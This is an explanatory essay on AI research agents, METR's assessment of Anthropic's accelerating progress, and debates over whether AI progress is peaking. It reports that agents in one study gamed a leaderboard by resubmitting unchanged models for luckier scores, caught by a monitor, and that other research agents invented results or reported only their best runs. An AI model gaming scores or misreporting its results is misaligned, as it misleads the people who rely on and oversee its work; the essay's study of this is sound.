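In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard.

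The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so agents had to improve on every one. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on that benchmark too. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise, which suggests that much of the success came from how people had designed the score.

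For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The people submitted an idea once, with no chance to see its score and revise it, whereas the agents mostly revised. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would still appear about 8 points better than average. The researchers suggest dividing the work so that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising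 methods, and people refine what the agents find.

They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. The August agents began with a survey of published work, so even the runs without a human idea drew on human research. The experiment shows that one more idea from a researcher added little, which does not necessarily conflict with the April result that different starting directions helped a lot.

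A Claude monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. The true number could be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Opus's score on an automated behaviour test rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is much more encouraging than April's production trial. But the agent had been improving the score on that same kind of test, while Anthropic's full training must also address problems outside these ten.

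### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose problems with no such score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for chips. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

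One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, even though no one yet knows the right answers.

The agents handled the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one software bug. They also gave the agents an extra day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The engineering went better than most colleagues expected. Before the experiment, nine of eleven had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

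The papers were another matter. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, couldn't see what the method was for. The agent's own main result showed that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique in a fair comparison. The agent had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a good reason, and the findings didn't hold up when it added more. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mostly by counting typical words, which comes close to assuming the answer. Africa found one result significant: a model could pick up the style of a misbehaving model without misbehaving.

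Viet Nguyen's main objection to the alarm paper was that the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The agent then recommended a simpler alarm. Nguyen thought this alarm was either a copy of one published method or a part of another, but he couldn't tell which because the paper's description contradicted itself. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

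Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But when those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and moved to safer, duller ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again, although they had spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

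To check whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the first by using real data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. I don't expect any of this to turn a score of 1 into an acceptance, because the objections are so specific. A more serious limit is that both companies have since released stronger models, and Anthropic's strongest model at the time wasn't available for this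 kind of test.

### Does the score explain the difference?

Agents may do well when a computer can score the result and badly when a person has to judge whether it is meaningful. The three projects fit this explanation, but they also differ in other ways.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an attempt | One number | Several benchmarks combined | Written reviews and ratings by AI |
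| A typical experiment | Under two hours of training | About 30 minutes of training | Varied, up to nine hours or more |
| Standard for success | Beat two people tuning old methods | Beat researchers' first ideas | Satisfy an expert at the level of a top conference |

Some of the difference may come from the standard the agents had to meet, shown in the last row. No researchers with a competing paper were asked whether the agents' 97% method deserved publication, and the NeurIPS agents were not given the easier goal of beating a researcher's first attempt.

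Reviewers have also accepted some papers by AI systems. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop. Scientific American reports that this took 15 hours and cost about $140. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, though people had contributed to them to varying degrees.

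These cases are only weak evidence against the simple explanation. Sakana's team submitted three papers, and one passed peer review. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. Reviewers also see only the finished paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University found that a version of the AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, invented results when experiments went wrong, or ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Finding this took "a lot of sleuthing", he says in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. A paper made with *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) also got into a conference, but only after people had thoroughly checked and edited it, so they supplied much of the judgment.

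Success rates look even higher when an AI judges the papers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) claims that 72.1% of its system's papers meet the standard for acceptance, as judged by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. That reviewer was the most lenient tool in the NeurIPS experiment, where it recommended accepting early drafts of work that the experts later rejected.

A much larger experiment ran on the research platform alphaXiv from August to November 2026, with agents from 35 laboratories producing 936 papers. AI judges who didn't know who had written each paper gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and recent human papers 7.00, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report. Human papers scored slightly higher on novelty, by 7.45 to 7.05, and on significance. But Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng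 nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a Vietnamese account, reports that when serious criticisms were checked by running the code, the main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already drawn criticism, so the result doesn't give an error rate for all 936 papers, but it is still hard to reconcile with a score of 9 for rigour.

Other exceptions to the rule are tasks that are easy to score but that agents still do poorly. Both NeurIPS agents exceeded their page limits, which are about as easy to score as anything in research. OpenAI's agents do worst on serving code, which is also fairly easy to test. A measurement doesn't help much if the agent loses track of it or if the work depends on a lot of context.

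A narrower explanation seems to fit better, namely that agents do well when they can make many attempts with little time or compute and reliable feedback shows which attempt was better. When its score rises from 40% to 45%, an agent can see that it should keep going in that direction. Ten "weak reject" reviews in a row show it that something is wrong, but not which of twenty objections is fatal. The NeurIPS agents had received the right criticism but couldn't tell which parts mattered most. Agents may also stop too early without an outside check, since *rTaste* (2026) cites evidence that they are overconfident about their success even on coding tasks with clear criteria.

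On this view, a good score lets people judge in advance. Chen and colleagues had to decide what counts as deception, which benchmarks capture it and which side effects are unacceptable before the agents could search. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from the April project, suggesting that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and that the bottleneck would then move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

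Agents given a whole research problem could accomplish a lot in the parts of AI development where the goal is a faster program or a higher benchmark score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of such work and how much depends on open-ended research. Choosing the question is the hardest part to score. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose its own questions and completed five papers without research input from people, but even AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality. In the alphaXiv experiment, people set the general directions, but agents still tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. People then had to go through the 936 papers to find the ones worth attention.

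## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic: has delegation sped up AI progress?

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't say how much of frontier AI development consists of the kind of work agents do well. But if agents are doing work that matters, a laboratory's models should be improving faster than they used to. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's internal records to find out whether Anthropic's models were, and published its assessment on 5 November.

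METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. This conclusion rests partly on a shaky measurement. METR also thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase, but that is closer to an informed guess.

### What METR was allowed to see

Anthropic invited METR in and gave it more information than any outside group had seen before. According to passages of the assessment that thezvi quotes, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on agents and internal staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though the interviews left out some sensitive topics and Anthropic occasionally declined to provide data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received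 access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't test their scores.

METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic and other AI companies give it access to models and tokens (in effect, free use of the models). It therefore depends on their goodwill to some extent, but it has criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. The team also hadn't expected to find a doubling, because it had thought that diminishing returns would make a large acceleration unlikely.

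Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted evidence.

### How much faster?

The best-known estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

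If the AECI tracks time horizons as closely as Epoch AI's index does, and the horizon used to double every four months, progress 1.9 times as fast would cut the doubling time to about nine weeks.

The 1.9 depends a good deal on how METR does the sum:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
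| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| With other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for which models were included or for assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing those assumptions can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

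Difficulty matters so much because an index like this has no natural unit. It measures a model's progress by which tasks the model can now solve. Solving several more of the hardest tasks is a big step if they lie far apart in difficulty, but may take only a small improvement if they are close together. Suppose the index shows a gain of 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If the hardest tasks are so close together that the 19 points should have been 12, progress sped up by a factor of 1.2 rather than 1.9.

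METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Anthropic finished training three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, The Indian Express reports. They mainly make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. With only the released models, thezvi says, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in pace otherwise.

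Adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This would fit Naam's explanation that Anthropic spent much of this period catching up with its competitors. If the industry's best models gain 14 points a year and a company that starts 7 points behind draws level within the year, that company gains 21 points, or 1.5 times as much, even though the frontier hasn't sped up. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the 1.4 could be too low, because METR presumably had no unreleased models from the other companies, and unreleased models pushed up Anthropic's own figure.

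METR based its overall judgment on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic redacted. METR wrote only that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, though thezvi shortens this to a confidence interval. Team members disagreed substantially, and "about twice" is the view of most of them.

The AECI relies on well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are the tasks that suit agents best. The index could therefore grow twice as fast while progress on open-ended research barely changed. METR gives this as a reason why it may be overestimating the acceleration. But METR also says that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

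### How much of it is due to AI?

METR first considered the usual explanation for better models, which is more computing power. It had the internal figures to check this, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra chips help explain why its models keep improving, but not why they start improving faster, which would require compute to grow at an increasing rate.

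That leaves better algorithms and better data, which could both have several causes. Anthropic may have hired more or better researchers, learned from competitors, or been lucky. In one interview Brinsa describes, a researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In another, a researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

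METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace would have risen by 20% without AI.

The interviews and surveys fit this estimate, but they would also fit a much lower one. Staff can see that they are running more experiments, but it's much harder for them to tell how much this improves the next model. So the inference from "not training compute" to "mostly AI" is weak, at least on the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

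The economist-style objection in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that training compute is the wrong kind of compute to rule out. Laboratories also use chips to test ideas before they train a finished model. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

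software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour and R&D compute both double, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. He says the result doesn't depend on this particular formula. Naam cites a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

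Tadepalli is right that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out other compute. But he argues from Anthropic's incentives, and the actual figures are private. It's also debatable what should get credit for the extra chips. If Anthropic bought them to run a queue of experiments that AI had produced, AI arguably deserves credit for the chips as well as the experiments, because Anthropic would have had little use for the chips without it. The distinction between AI and chips matters more for policy. Tadepalli points out that if experiments need chips as much as they need agents, a government could slow the process by limiting R&D compute.

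### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about the earlier estimate of 4, offers a good test of what such a claim would mean. If the claim is true, Anthropic should be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give up all AI assistance and have technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful in spring 2026. For the October figure to be true, each eight-hour day would have to be worth 96 hours.

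Still, a twelvefold uplift and a twofold acceleration don't contradict each other. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labour with the same R&D compute makes software progress about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), because experiments still have to wait for chips. Software is also only one source of better models. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from growth in training compute, which hasn't sped up. The overall pace is then

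0.5 + 0.5 × 3.9 ≈ 2.5

times the old one. If staff overestimate their uplift by a factor of two and the true figure is 6, the same sum gives about 1.8. The assumption of one half is only for illustration, but METR's estimate of 2 lies between these results. The calculation also ignores any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, which would bring both results down.

Experiments can measure uplift better than asking people to guess. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives it extra training for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

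This design solves two problems in METR's trials with open-source developers. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to refuse to take part, and nobody can keep their favourite tasks out of the trial. But the design measures only how much better one model is than another, not how much either helps compared with no AI. The task, making a program faster, is also the well-specified kind that Claude does best. METR labels the pilot a research note that has had less review than its full studies.

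### Will anything slow it down next year?

METR considered whether algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data might stop the acceleration within 12 months, and saw no convincing evidence of a serious limit in any of them. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks.

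The list doesn't explicitly include people's ability to check what agents produce, which was a bottleneck in several of the software projects. Checking may come under algorithmic progress, since unreliable results would slow that too. But a company's benchmark scores can keep rising while its staff understand less and less of how the gains are made, so a search for limits on capability could miss this problem.

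According to ETV Bharat, AI still mainly assists Anthropic's researchers, but the researchers described "signs of life" for AI making major autonomous contributions to model training. METR is concerned that such contributions could speed up AI progress further.

### The early warning

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated its research. Naam describes it as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August placed the company just short of that threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less sure of this because its models did so well on its most concrete tests that the results were no longer very informative.

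METR also read the private version of the report, where the doubt was more obvious. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. "Roughly 2" would have given readers a much better idea than "not yet by a factor of 2", though the latter is literally true of 1.97. METR says the public report understated the acceleration overall.

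In its companion review, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed this threshold, even though they posed little catastrophic risk. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it before they become dangerous. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the stronger claim that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. Her claim is more plausible for October than for July, because Anthropic had newer models by October.

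Anthropic's own estimates have also risen. The September system card that thezvi cites gives a figure of at least 1.5 but doesn't claim a doubling, and the Haiku card gives 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 came about six weeks after the September card. Some of this increase comes from adding newer models to the data, so the three figures don't show that AI's contribution grew by a quarter in that time.

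Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the comparison. METR's 1.9 is today's pace relative to an earlier pace, while the August report compares research with AI to research without it. If the pace has doubled and would have reached 1.2 without AI, then AI makes research 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If the pace has tripled and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the ratio is about 2.1. If the pace has doubled but AI accounts for only Tadepalli's lower share, the ratio is at most about 1.3. All of these ratios should be a little higher because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. Calling it "plausible" that Anthropic has crossed the threshold seems about right.

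### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them partly on safety grounds, arguing that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR.

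Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with OpenAI's publication of its agents' success rates. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI didn't publish which research methods made its models better. But it shows that a company can publish useful measurements without revealing those methods. A competitor probably wouldn't benefit much from a table of staff survey results, for example.

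METR recorded Anthropic's reasons for the redactions without endorsing them, and told readers that they have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The hidden evidence may be stronger than the published part, as some have assumed and as thezvi reads METR as implying. But METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts could read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and say whether they would draw the same conclusions, which would reveal very little to competitors. thezvi relays a more forceful suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

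Neither would do much about the delay. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, but the public didn't learn until November that it existed or what it implied about the pace of progress. Brinsa points out that if each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, the same delay will cover more and more of the development that outsiders are trying to assess. McCandlish says METR's assessment is separate from Anthropic's plan for evaluators who work inside the company continuously and could in principle notice such changes as they happen.

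## Is AI progress approaching a peak?

METR saw nothing that would seriously hold back Anthropic's models over the next year, though it wasn't confident about this. Other people think AI progress is close to levelling off. It's hard to judge who is right because a "peak" can mean at least four things:

- Capability stops rising. Next year's best models are no better than this year's.
- Growth slows. Models keep improving, but by less each year.
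- One method runs out. Larger training runs, for example, stop helping much.
- Economic usefulness levels off. Models do better on tests, but people get little more value from them.

AI progress would peak in the strict sense only if capability stopped rising, and the best-known critics mostly argue for one of the other claims. One of these claims can also be true without the others. If larger training runs stop bringing improvements, capability can still rise as fast as before because developers switch to other methods, which is roughly what happened after 2024.

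### Two earlier plateaus

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its competitors were gaining less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the leading promoters of this "scaling", told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for "the next thing". The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes a new consensus around inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each task. It says it was premature to conclude that scaling through larger training runs was over.

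The industry largely changed course. OpenAI and others built reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models learn through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI (2026) credits them with faster progress on leading benchmarks. It estimates that the best score on its capability index, the ECI, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The reports may well have been right about one method, but anyone who concluded that AI progress as a whole was about to slow was wrong.

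The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off a similar debate. Many users had expected a large improvement and found a modest one, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called the model overdue and overhyped. But GPT-5 was a poor test of whether larger training runs still produced better models, because it used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI (2025).

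Users were also comparing GPT-5 with o3, a model only four months older. At a steady 14 points a year on the ECI, models improve by fewer than 5 points in four months, whereas GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-4. When companies release models more often, each release looks less impressive even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

### What has happened since 2024

The ECI shows no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026. The scores below come from Epoch AI, and the last column shows each gain divided by the time it took.

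| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Four models are only a rough guide, and Epoch AI's scores differ slightly between editions. Epoch AI's trend line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which suggests that growth is faster than before but steady. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, 1.9 times the earlier pace, suggests a more recent acceleration.

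Time horizons rose quickly too, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the recent rate at tenfold a year. The post predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of compute and companies can no longer multiply RL compute so easily. METR's tasks can't show whether growth has slowed, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

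Scores on two hard tests also rose quickly. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, but the 62.7% figure is the one comparable with the other models' scores. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between.

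All these measures favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that RL works best on such tasks, and that companies concentrate it on the abilities they care about. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says benchmarks have therefore become less representative of everything else a model does. The scores are strong evidence against a plateau in well-specified work but much weaker evidence about other work.

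### Why a full score can't show a plateau

When models solve nearly every problem on a test, their scores level off even if their capability keeps growing, so the chart looks like a peak. Ho and colleagues' formula for the ECI shows how this happens. Suppose this year's model scores 50% on a test with α = 2, and capability rises by one unit every year. The models from the next three years would score 88%, 98% and 99.8%, so the yearly gain would shrink from 38 percentage points to less than 2.

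Mistakes in a test can cap scores below 100%. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95% and appears to have stopped improving. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an archive of its posts.

A nearly full score can't show that growth continues, either. After Astra's 97.6%, the next model could score about the same whether it is far better or no better. A harder test only partly solves the problem because, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, its scores aren't comparable with those on the old test. The ECI avoids this by linking many tests, but it works only while some of them are still hard for the best models.

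### Does the cost of agents make the trend unsustainable?

Ord makes the most careful case that growth will slow. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he asked what an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. If an agent spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10. Time horizons could keep growing while this hourly cost also rises, in which case part of the trend would come from spending more per hour of work replaced.

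He took the data from a METR chart of what agents achieve at different levels of spending. Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest, but $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones, the same as a human software engineer. The figure for o3 reached $350. At that level an agent fails half the time, so each success costs twice as much, even if someone can tell at once which attempts failed.

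Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covers few models, and he suspects that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were too high. His wider argument, which doesn't depend on those prices, is that every form of compute scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to deliver steady gains, and no input can grow exponentially forever. He expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He doesn't rule out that new methods will keep arriving in time, as they did for decades in chip manufacturing.

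The best reply is that high prices don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, another model needed 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that much of the progress on benchmarks relied on more expensive models, but that the price of reaching any given score then fell very quickly.

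Epoch AI estimates that a task that costs ten times the human price when an agent first manages it would match that price 12 to 17 months later. This delay needn't slow the frontier, but it matters more to a laboratory that wants its newest model to do research now than to customers, who can wait. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so Ord is surely right on this point that something has to change.

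### Chips, power and data

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a chip shortage is probably near, particularly for the long tasks that agents do. Frontier models would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Epoch AI also doesn't expect any data centre to have much more capacity than Colossus 2, the largest in operation, until the second half of 2027. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

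These limits could easily slow progress in 2027, but they don't look permanent. Epoch AI expects data centres to return to their earlier growth trend by early 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. More efficient software also gets more work from each chip. Companies have also slowed some of their work deliberately, which would look the same on a chart as a slowdown caused by these limits.

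Data is harder to assess. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Developers can gain from that filtering only once, but they can also create new problems for RL. It is reasonable to hope that AI systems will come to do much of that work, though this is not yet established, as OpenAI's agents still completed only 29% of such jobs unaided in October.

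### Is the architecture a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text won't gain the understanding of the physical world that a child gets from watching and acting. He instead wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

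LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces text one piece at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model can't recover from, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but models can recover from many errors. The agents that rewrote Bun made thousands of mistakes and fixed most of them because the compiler and the tests repeatedly exposed them.

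The ARC-AGI-3 results are also some evidence against LeCun's view, since the test measures how well a system copes with something new. They don't refute him, because puzzles on a screen are much simpler than a kitchen or a building site. But his claim is about whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, which is a distant goal. The models could fall short of it and still speed up software and AI research for years, and they might even help researchers find the architecture that replaces them.

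### Reliability

Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable, because a system that solves a hard problem may fail at an easy one. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

METR's data support him more than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task (counted in human working time), a 50% horizon of that length would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. So Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks much more often than its success at long ones would suggest. A rough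 fit to OpenAI's real tasks shows a similar pattern, with an 80% horizon that hardly changed between March and October 2026.

One answer is that reliability on METR's tasks has improved since then. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Another is that an agent can try again when the result is easy to check. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But attempts often aren't independent. If an agent fails because it wasn't given important information, it will probably fail all five times.

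I think Marcus's argument is more persuasive as a claim about usefulness than about capability. It helps explain why agents can get much better while people still have to check them.

### Is usefulness levelling off?

Revenue growth suggests that AI progress is not approaching a peak. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026.

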